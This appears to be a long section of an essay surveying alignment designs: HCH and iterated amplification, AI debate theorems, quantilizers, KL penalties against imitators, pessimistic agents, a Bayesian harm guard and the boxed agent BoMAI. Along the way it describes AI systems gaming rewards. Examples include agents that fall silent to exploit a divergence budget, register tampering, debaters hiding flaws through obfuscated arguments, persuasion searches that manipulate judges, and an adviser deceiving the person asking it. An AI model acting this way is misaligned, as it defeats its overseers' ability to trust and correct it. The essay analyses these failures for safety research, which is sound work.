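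Leake and Persson wrote that they believed their formalization filled in most of the critical details, which is more than anyone has claimed for coherent extrapolated volition. But it is still only a definition, and nobody has proved that its location rule would find the intended files in a universe like ours, or that its counterfactuals would leave the researcher able to answer. The second part of Orthogonal's plan is an AI that can pursue whatever formal goal it receives, and no such AI exists. Unlimited computing power would help such an AI perform its search, but it would not determine which of the possible replacements the designers meant.

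## HCH, a person who can consult unlimited copies of themselves

Before Leake described a researcher who passes her notes along a line, a week at a time, Christiano had described an arrangement in which copies of one person answer each other's questions. He published it in January 2016 and reposted it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought it was the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he added that it had plenty of problems.

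### A tree of short tasks

The definition refers to itself, so it is easier to build from the bottom. Let HCH₀(Q) be the answer Hugh gives to a question Q without help. Then

HCHₙ(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCHₙ₋₁.

Hugh also has a time limit, say a day, and his clock stops while he waits for answers. Suppose each Hugh may ask ten questions and there are six levels below the first. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 Hughs. If each works the full day, together they do about 3,000 years of work.

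Imagine asking this tree how many prime numbers there are below ten million.

1. The first Hugh divides the range into ten blocks of a million numbers and asks for the count in each.
2. Each of the ten Hughs below him divides his block into ten smaller blocks and does the same.
3. After six divisions, each of the million Hughs at the bottom has ten consecutive numbers, such as 4,567,890 to 4,567,899. Apart from 2 and 5, only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 can be prime. Testing those four takes at most about 1,800 divisions, a dull day's work with a calculator.
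4. Every other Hugh adds up the ten counts he receives. The first gets 78,498 for the first million, 70,435 for the second, and so on, and reports a total of 664,579.

Few questions have such an obvious division. A commenter under Christiano's post imagined Hugh trying to prove a conjecture. He can't see how to prove it, but he could with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks a copy to prove each one. The copy working on A may ask for three more lemmas, and a copy who gets nowhere can report that. Copies in separate branches don't know about each other's work, so they might prove the same lemma thousands of times, but this doesn't matter when computing power is unlimited.

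Without numbered levels, the definition of HCH would not settle on one answer. If Hugh always passed his question on unchanged, no copy would work on it, and the definition would be satisfied whether every copy answered "yes" or every copy answered "no". One commenter suggested a worse solution, a universal answer that brainwashes each reader into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH has many solutions if the copies can keep asking questions forever, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones. Numbering the levels rules them out because HCH₆ depends only on HCH₅, and so on down to HCH₀, where Hugh works alone.

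A large enough finite computer could therefore calculate HCH for any fixed number of levels, provided that it had a working model of Hugh. Computing power alone does not provide that model, and if Hugh were defined as the shortest program that fits a recording, the malign prior argument would apply to the scheme.

### Weak, strong and approximate versions

In the version described so far, now known as weak HCH, each Hugh sees only his own question and the answers to the questions he asks. In strong HCH, the copies can also talk to each other directly and share a memory. A message can then point to a library that nobody could read in a day, and a lemma has to be proved only once. The Hughs could also carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, like clerks with unlimited paper. But a misleading document in the shared memory can reach every Hugh.

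Christiano also defined versions that someone might approximate with real software:

- **HCHᴾ** uses a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ** uses a reinforcement learner A. It is A's output when A tries to get the best evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.
- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** uses a prediction market, which forecasts what a person would say after consulting the market's own forecasts.

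For HCHᴾ, P only has to predict what one man, Hugh, would write while P answers his questions. Researchers could train P by having the real Hugh work this way and correcting P whenever it failed to predict what he wrote. HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH, which would require P to forecast what a million Hughs would conclude together. Nobody has ever seen that happen, so P would have no examples to learn from.

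In HCHᴾ, Hugh works with P's answers, so if P is bad at proving lemmas, Hugh will receive bad lemmas and P will learn to predict how he responds to them. Christiano therefore expected HCHᴾ to be easier to implement than a prediction of HCH but generally less accurate. With a fixed number of levels and a perfect predictor of Hugh, the two would be the same.

His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as the learner it uses, but that the versions built on predictions probably could not match the systems they use. But A searches for answers Hugh will rate highly, and a strong enough search may find some that mislead him.

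Iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano developed with colleagues, works similarly to HCHᴾ. Hugh answers questions with a model's help, engineers train a new model to give the answers he reached, and he uses the new model to help answer harder questions. With unlimited computing power, this process might approach HCH.

### What the tree could compute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) estimated the power of such schemes by replacing the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

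| What H does | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Checks a solution that somebody else provides | NP, those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time |
| Consults copies of itself in a tree of polynomial depth | PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

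A tree can be exponentially large even if its depth is only polynomial, so the last row covers some enormous calculations. A computer can still work through the tree with little memory, because at any moment it only has to store the path from the first worker to the current one.

Shannon's chess search has the same form as HCH, with one person evaluating each position. A tree of people who knew only the rules would therefore play perfect chess if each person could ask one question about each legal move.

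The comparison assumes an idealized setting in which H never makes a mistake, every message is short enough for H to read, and an exponential number of workers is available. The problem must also be precisely defined, with a fixed rule for combining the partial answers. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. An unlimited computer could solve every problem in PSPACE without any Hughs, but the result also shows that limited workers can, in principle, direct a calculation far beyond what any of them could follow.

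We can learn little from it about questions with no agreed method, such as how to discover new physics. A commenter asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a tree could solve if it had ten levels in total and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

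### The case that HCH stays aligned

The hope that HCH would serve Hugh's values rests on an argument by induction.

1. Hugh, working alone on an ordinary question, sincerely tries to give a helpful answer.
2. If everyone Hugh consults works like that, then Hugh's answer with their help is also a sincere and helpful one.
3. Repeating step 2 extends this to a tree of any depth.

No one has to write down Hugh's values, because every worker already has them. The workers reason with human concepts and write in ordinary language, so the final answer is less likely to depend on a strange interpretation of the question. No worker spends a century alone in a room, as Christiano's earlier volunteer might. Unlike AIXI, the tree searches for a high score only if Hugh sets up such a search.

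Christiano limited the claim to a person who is suitably prudent and wise. He also saw a tradeoff between safety and ability, since a more guarded person is more likely to produce answers that reflect his interests but is less capable. Most objections to HCH concern the second step, which assumes that combining good workers produces a good whole.

### Whether hard thinking divides into small tasks

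In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky's general complaint was that he could not find one set of concrete details that would make the scheme work. He thought Christiano's answers to some of his objections made other difficulties worse.

A person who works on each task for only five minutes has little time to go astray, but he cannot learn a new subject. In ten years he could become a mathematician, but his values may change along the way. If the tasks are short, expertise has to be stored in the notes, and much of it may not fit there. A physicist who has worked on a problem for years has a sense of which ideas are promising that she may be unable to write down. A thousand newcomers who had each read one page of her textbook would not have that sense.

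Wentworth has argued that real organizations show how badly dividing up hard problems works. Companies often fail at it, despite having every reason to do it well. Some of those failures come from costs and conflicts that HCH doesn't have, since all the Hughs want the same things and their labor is free. But Hugh would still have to decide where to divide a problem, and before anyone has understood a subject, the right sub-questions may be as hard to find as the answer. He could ask his copies to propose every approach they can think of and then try them all. That would work for problems whose solutions he can recognize, such as proofs, but much less well for those where recognizing success takes an expert's judgment.

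The AI theorist Wei Dai asked how HCH could match Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who found remarkable formulas but could not explain how. If his insights did not come from explicit steps, HCH could not reproduce them by working through explicit steps.

In mathematics, where a test can replace a judgment, a tree of copies with unlimited computing power can replace Ramanujan's insight with search. If formulas use ten symbols, each copy can ask ten questions, one for each possible next symbol, and thirty levels of copies are enough to write down every formula thirty symbols long. Other copies can test each formula numerically and try to prove those that pass. The tree would find every true formula of that length that has a proof within its reach, including any of Ramanujan's.

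Perception and language are harder to break into steps. A translator often knows that a phrase sounds right without knowing why. Christiano has suggested that the workers might sometimes have to rely on a statistical pattern that they cannot break down. They could extract such patterns by training a large neural network by hand, but the argument that every step is human reasoning would not apply to what the network learned.

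### Errors, harmful messages and rules

Hughs will also make mistakes. Suppose each gets one task in a thousand wrong, and any answer based on a wrong answer is also wrong. In a tree of 1,111,111 people, the final answer would almost certainly be wrong.

Repetition can fix this if the mistakes are independent. Let each Hugh put every sub-question to three copies and accept the majority's answer. A sub-answer is then wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about 3q² if q is the probability that one copy's answer is wrong. With ten sub-questions,

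q ≈ 0.001 + 10 × 3q²,

which gives a q of about 0.00103. Since this doesn't depend on the number of levels, a very deep tree would be almost as reliable as one person. In this example, repetition keeps the error rate under control as long as each worker slips less than about once in 120 tasks.

But the three copies are the same man, so if a question is misleading, they will probably all misunderstand it in the same way, and the majority answer will be wrong. Exact copies in identical circumstances would even make the same random slips, so the wording or the method would have to differ between copies. Words could also shift slightly in meaning from one level to the next, and these shifts could add up.

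A persuasive message is more dangerous than a careless mistake. Suppose Hugh asks for the best case for a policy, and his copies search all possible one-page essays for the one he finds most convincing. They will choose that essay whether or not it is true. Because every reader in the tree is a copy of Hugh, it is likely to convince all of them.

A careful Hugh would not order such a search, and he could ask other copies to check any message for tricks. He could also limit messages to a few words. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's mind, but short messages give each copy less context for noticing that something is wrong.

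To make up for this, researchers could write a manual that tells Hugh how to handle each type of question. In the extreme case, the manual would be a table of perhaps 100 million questions, with the sub-questions for each and a rule for combining the answers. Hugh's own judgment would then hardly matter, and the system's safety would depend on the researchers who wrote the manual. Wei Dai objected that this gives up one attraction of Christiano's approach, that researchers would not have to foresee every critical problem in reasoning before building the system. A person with a manual is still somewhat more robust than a table, because he can notice a typing error and answer the intended question.

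Workers who follow rules may also create something that none of them understands. With enough people and paper, the tree could run AIXI-tl. Each Hugh would sincerely and competently copy symbols, add numbers or compare two totals, yet together they would produce an agent that would try to seize its reward. No worker might ever see enough of the calculation to realize this. If "helpful" means only that each worker does his own task properly, this is a counterexample to the second step of the induction. Requiring every Hugh to understand what his task is for would save the step, but he may not be able to understand this in a single day when the task is part of an enormous calculation.

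### From factored cognition to debate

HCH's supporters looked for evidence in small experiments. Ought, a research organization, studied what it called factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In one trial, people evaluated claims about movie reviews while seeing only one step of the argument at a time. This tests the kind of restriction that HCH imposes, but one person can read a whole movie review, so even complete success would be weak evidence that physics can be divided up this way.

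Debate approximates HCH with far less human labor. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters and H as the judge, a debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that an HCH tree of polynomial depth can solve.

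The prime-counting question shows why. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 664,580 primes below ten million and gives a count for each block of a million. If the total is wrong, at least one of the ten counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice must then give a count for each tenth of that block. After Bob has made six such choices, they are arguing about only ten numbers, which the judge can test. The debate follows a single branch, so one day of a judge's time replaces the work of 1,111,111 Hughs, provided Bob always knows which count is wrong.

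The 2018 paper also describes a toy version in which an image classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognized 59.4% of digits from randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two programs took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a different digit. The program arguing for the correct digit therefore had an advantage. But neither program could lie about a pixel's color, so the test left out the false claims that debaters can make in words.

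In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious problem for debate that had already appeared in experiments, called the "obfuscated arguments problem". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

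Bob knows Alice is wrong, but he doesn't know which range to challenge. If there are ten ranges at each of six levels and only one range per level contains a factor, Bob will find the flaw by blind guessing in one debate out of a million. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can win without being any cleverer than Bob.

This problem comes entirely from limited computing power. A debater with an unlimited computer would factor the number and point to the flaw, and a complete HCH tree would check every range. Obfuscation is therefore no objection to HCH as an ideal, though it does weaken the assumption that trained systems would behave like that ideal.

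### What debate theory has proved since

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the debater with the correct answer can have the higher expected payoff even when both debaters have limited time. However, they must write out a complete argument that people could check, which loses much of the advantage of following only one branch.

Prover-estimator debate still follows a single branch. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she builds an argument in which one of ten subclaims is false but she doesn't know which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice then cannot reliably find an estimate that is far off, so she earns almost no reward.

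For an honest Alice to win, the theorem requires two things:

- **Provability.** She must be able to answer every subquestion that her argument raises.
- **Stability.** If each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

Suppose that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all of its 100 lemmas, one error ruins it and ρ is 100, so the protocol may reject the proof even if it is correct. The protocol doesn't rely on stability to catch false arguments, because Bob can win against them on average with somewhat more computation than Alice uses. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, who later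 became co-authors, found the error and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens the guarantee. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. If Alice's answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of keeping the debate on a false claim, so d rounds have at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her.

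With 99 subclaims at each step, six levels and a ρ of 4, a complete tree would have about 940 billion claims at the bottom. One debate would have at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a false answer, and about 19,000 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it relies only on human judges' answers to questions, without any other information about how they think.

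*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to the unlimited case. It shows that a judge can decide any question that debate can settle while reading very little of what the all-powerful debaters write. Suppose Alice claims to know the output of a circuit with about a billion logic gates. She writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one she got wrong. The judge reads the 30-bit address and three one-bit values, those of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of 33 bits. In general, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

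These theorems assume that the judge is right about the small question at the end. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when the judge is sometimes wrong and the debaters have to learn from the verdicts. For any number d above 1, it constructs a problem that a learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but where k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can fall toward the rate of wrong feedback. The paper also points out that debaters may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. Unlimited computing power would let them search for one if they knew exactly how the judge decides, but it would not correct the judge's errors.

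### Adviser or agent

HCH answers questions, so it is an adviser. A designer can easily turn it into an agent by building a machine that repeatedly asks HCH what to do next, given everything the machine has observed, and then does it. With a working model of Hugh and a fixed number of levels, this specifies an agent that a vast but finite computer could run. The designer doesn't have to find diamonds in a world model or extract a utility function from anyone's behavior. The agent would also know that dropping an anvil on its computer would be a bad idea, because Hugh knows this.

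The quality of HCH's advice would depend on who Hugh is and how he divides up his work. Theorems about PSPACE don't establish whether he would discover new physics or recognize a persuasive lie. A wise and altruistic Hugh might not be an obedient adviser. If asked about a holiday, he might send a cure for cancer instead, and he might deceive the person asking if he thought it would do enough good. Honesty would not remove every danger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still disclose information that it should not.

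The best way to get an aligned superintelligence from HCH may be to ask it how to build one. The Hughs could spend millions of years of labor on the question, and their answer might be correct. But the designer would have to take it on trust, as with the answer from Christiano's volunteer. HCH therefore specifies an adviser of unknown quality. It would count as the specification of an aligned agent only if someone proved the second step of the induction for some real person and some way of dividing the work, which nobody has done.

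## Agents built to be cautious instead of given the right goal

A designer who cannot prove that an agent will do good may still be able to prove that it will avoid disaster. Designs with this smaller aim do not specify human values. They allow for errors in the agent's goal and are meant to limit the damage, usually by constraining the agent based on what a trusted person does. Such a proof is useful only if the agent could still do what people want a superintelligence for, such as finding cures that nobody has thought of, and if the proof does not assume that the hard part of the problem is already solved.

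### Quantilizers

An AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market may find that the most profitable plan causes a crash. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) uses this example to introduce the quantilizer, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer needs a utility function U, a distribution γ that gives each action the probability that a trusted person would take it, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their combined probability under γ reaches q, and picks one at random in proportion to γ.

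Each action that it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted person's. Suppose one in a million of a careful trader's plans would crash the market. If q is 0.01, a quantilizer based on that trader causes a crash with probability at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The designer doesn't have to mention crashes, because the bound holds for every kind of harm at once. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

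An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold could meet it by building a maximizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is less likely to do this. If the trusted person would hardly ever build a maximizer, the quantilizer will build one at most 1/q times as often as that person would.

#### Why the bound weakens

The trader's quantilizer reaches a crash rate of one in ten thousand only if all the plans that cause a crash are in the top 1%. If it judged plans poorly, it would scatter these plans through the ranking, and its crash rate would stay near one in a million. If it judged plans better, it would recognize that these plans are profitable and rank them at the top.

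A capable agent is also supposed to find plans that people rarely produce, which requires a small q. If one plan in a billion would work, q must be about 10^(−9), and the bound on the crash rate becomes 0.000001 / 10^(−9) = 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The guarantee is informative only while q is larger than the disaster rate, so good plans must be more common than disastrous ones among the things the trusted person might do. That may be true of a trading day, but nobody knows whether it is true of designing a machine that people could invent only by luck.

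Repeated choices make this worse. Suppose the trusted trader tosses a coin before each of 20 trades to decide whether to buy or sell, and the agent always takes the better of the two options (q = 0.5). Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the coin, but the agent's whole sequence of trades is certain, whereas the coin would produce it about once in a million times. If that sequence causes a crash, the crash is certain too. The agent could instead rank whole sequences and pick one at random from the top half. No sequence would then be more than twice as likely as under the coin, but the agent could barely improve on the coin. To do as well as before, it would need a q of about one in a million.

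Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines what the guarantee assumes about the effects that U leaves out. Suppose that these effects are never better than neutral and that they cost the trusted person k on average. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected score on U minus k/q. Take k = 0.1, and suppose the trusted person scores 50:

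| Strategy | Expected score on U | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person exactly | 50 | 49.9 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 80 | 70 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.001 | 90 | −10 |

If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, half of a person's actions might have remote effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000, averaging 0. A quantilizer could then pick only from the harmful half. MIRI reports that Taylor had also found this weakness. This weakness matters for a superintelligence because its actions could affect the whole future.

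Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize that reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agent in every game, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, which the guarantee didn't cover. The guarantee covered only a pinball game, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments used learned approximations of quantilizers.

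A participant in a discussion published in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A vast but finite computer could rank every action directly, but it would still need γ, which requires an accurate model of the trusted person.

### Staying close to an imitator

The obvious way to get such a model is to learn it from the person's behavior. Engineers do something similar when they train language models with rewards. They start from a base model that imitates human text, and they penalize the trained model for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

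KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(a) × log( π(a) / b(a) ),

where π is the trained policy and b is the base. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is in bits. If the base would behave in some way with a probability of 2^(−50), a policy that always behaves that way has a divergence of 50 bits.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may fail when the base is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. Their argument uses a simple event E that has not happened yet, such as a thermometer in the room passing 40 degrees for the first time.

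1. For every hypothesis about the person, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that she will maximize the agent's reward.
2. The twin's program is only slightly longer. It needs a description of E, a description of the reward, a number that tells it how good a policy to look for, and a few lines of code. Say this comes to 50 bits.
3. No observation before E can distinguish a hypothesis from its twin. The imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−50) to the person becoming a reward maximizer after E.
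4. The agent waits for E and then follows the twins. It pays about 50 bits once, and the rest of its life costs almost nothing.

Spread over a million actions, 50 bits averages 0.00005 bits per action. The agent may be doing things the real person would never do, which would make its divergence from her infinite, but the penalty measures only its divergence from the imitator.

More data hardly helps. Some events stop being new as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other measures of distance can be worse. If the limit is on the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base is a perfect copy of the person.

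#### The silent teacher

The same paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral's base model wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a program's rating of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Mixtral was also the base for the penalty, and each agent could diverge from it by a fixed total of either 10 or 20 nats (units that use the natural logarithm) over a whole conversation. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always adopt a behavior that the base would show in about one conversation in 22,000.

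The agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing as well. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget in the first few turns. Silence then used very little of what remained, because a base model gives a high probability to another empty line after several in a row. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same budget, the 20-nat agents were silent in a larger share of their turns.

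Real teachers probably ignore their students like this less than once in 22,000 conversations, so the agents had moved further from human behavior than from the model of it. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian reasoner and silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. But it does show an agent using a small budget to change its behavior permanently.

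#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a different base, which considers every sufficiently plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three models are plausible:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 |

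The bottom row adds up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks the person what to do. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she would. A policy kept within a given divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the person, so the agent will not take any action that she would never take.

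The true model is likely to stay plausible if the threshold is low enough. In Bayesian reasoning, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. So if the threshold is below δ times that starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

With a low threshold, many models count as plausible, so the imitator often asks for help. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite total over all time. The probability of asking at step t can therefore fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and further requests indefinitely.

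Cohen and colleagues describe the resulting performance as decently superhuman and admit that their approach limits what a superintelligence could do. The limit is much like the quantilizer's. An agent with a budget of b bits can reliably do only what the person would do with a probability of at least about 2^(−b), and a budget large enough for inventions far beyond her ability may also allow disasters that she would cause only by accident. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the imitator. Unlimited computing power would solve that problem but would not relax the limit.

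### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier applied pessimism to an agent's models of the world. The agent pursues reward and updates its beliefs as AIXI does. At each step, it collects its most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

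If β is 0.95 in the parcel example, the pessimistic agent considers both the task program and the register program. Tampering even once earns nothing under the task program, which lowers the worst case, so the agent, unlike AIXI, keeps sorting no matter how many steps remain. If the register program instead had probability 8/9 and β were only 0.85, the agent would consider only that program and tamper at once. Cohen and Hutter make a similar informal argument but warn against relying on it without a proof.

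Pessimism discourages the agent from experimenting, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, in proportion to its belief in them, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor takes over if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the probability of the mentor taking over falls to zero.

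#### The safety theorem

Let E be any event that has not happened, such as an action that releases a plague. The safety theorem concerns a world W_E, which is identical to the real one except that all rewards are 0 forever once E happens. If w is the agent's prior weight for W_E, then with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens. W_E resembles the Hell that Leike and Hutter used to trap AIXI in a bad policy, but here it keeps the agent safe:

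1. Until E happens, W_E predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no evidence can count against it.
2. The true model's weight rarely falls far below its starting value. The weight of W_E is a fixed fraction of it and rarely falls far either.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always includes W_E among its models.
4. Any plan that causes E immediately has a worst case of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a better worst case and calls the mentor if there is none.

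The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. This is a real advance on methods that require a list of forbidden outcomes. But the theorem has several conditions:

- The true world is one of the agent's models.
- The set of models is rich enough to contain W_E, which requires that a program can tell from the agent's history and its next action, within set limits of time and memory, whether the action counts as E.
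- Real rewards never fall below some positive number, so that the agent doesn't call the mentor forever.
- Somebody trusts the mentor not to cause the catastrophe.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If W_E takes 1,000 bits to describe, a 99% guarantee needs a β that differs from 1 by about 10^(−303). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the agent starts with well-informed beliefs. If the true model then had half the weight and W_E needed 20 more bits than the true model, β could differ from 1 by about five billionths.

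#### Good things are unprecedented too

The theorem applies to every new event, good or bad. "The first cure for Alzheimer's disease" takes no longer to describe than "the first engineered plague". At any β that reliably stops the agent from causing the plague, the agent will probably not be the first to produce the cure either. Cohen and Hutter show in a corollary that a sufficiently pessimistic agent sees no use in unprecedented events, so the mentor would have to cure the first patient.

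The agent can still do better than its mentor at familiar tasks. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter also expect it to exploit the many patterns that people overlook but that are 99% certain given the evidence. This could be very valuable in running a power grid or a warehouse, but people want a superintelligence largely for things nobody has done before.

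The mentor may also be less safe than she seems. She may have avoided disasters partly because she never had the means to cause one. The agent calls on her when its models' predictions differ most, which may be halfway through a plan she doesn't understand, with equipment that only the agent can operate well.

### A predictor that checks for harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses pessimism to check another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) supposes that a Bayesian predictor has a set of theories, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. For each theory i, multiply its present weight by the probability of harm that it predicts, and call the largest of these products M. If p is the prior weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step,

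true probability of harm ≤ M / (δ × p).

Suppose p and δ are both 0.1, and only one theory, with a weight of 0.0001, predicts harm, with a probability of 100%. The true probability of harm is then at most 0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 1%, so a guard that accepted risks of up to 1% would allow the action. If the theory's weight were 0.01, the bound would be 100% and the guard would block the action, even though the weighted average of the theories' predictions would be only 1%. As with the pessimistic imitator, the true theory stays in the set of plausible theories if the threshold is low enough, so the guard could use the highest risk that any of them predicts.

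Nobody knows p, since that would require knowing which theory is true. If the true theory took 1,000 bits to describe, p might be about 2^(−1000). The guard would then have to block almost everything until the evidence had ruled out nearly every theory that predicted harm.

Defining harm is a larger difficulty. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids E without anyone describing it, but this predictor has to calculate a probability of harm from each theory. If its theories are arbitrary programs, identifying harm in them is the ontology identification problem again, with "harm" in place of "diamond". The designers could define harm through something observable, such as an alarm that people press, but then an action that disabled the alarm would count as safe.

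The guard would let the agent do new things as long as every plausible theory agreed that they were harmless, so the guarded agent could be more useful than the pessimistic agent. But safety then depends on a correct definition of harm, which requires some of the knowledge of human values that cautious designs were meant to do without.

### A boxed agent with a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proposes an agent designed to have no motive for taking power. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence or BoMAI, works in short episodes in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers and enters its rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. Any power it gained outside the room would come too late to increase that reward, so it has no reason to seek it.

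The paper claims that BoMAI becomes indifferent to outside power in the limit, after it has learned enough. Early on, it may believe a false model in which its reward depends on events outside the room. The evidence may never refute such a model, just as honest work never refuted the register program. The proof therefore relies on a prior that penalizes models for using memory, and assumes that a model that tracks the outside world needs more memory than an equally accurate one that doesn't. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about programs nobody has examined. The room must also be sealed, which is an engineering problem rather than a computational one.

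With unlimited computing power, BoMAI could be a powerful adviser, finding proofs, designs and arguments that no person would find. But it aims for whatever makes the operator enter a high number before the episode ends. If the operator can check a proof, giving a correct one is a good way to get a high number. The operator can judge a plan for the next fifty years only by how good it looks, however, so BoMAI would search for the plan that looks best. It has no incentive to harm people outside the room, but it also has no incentive to avoid harming them through a bad plan that the operator takes out of the room.

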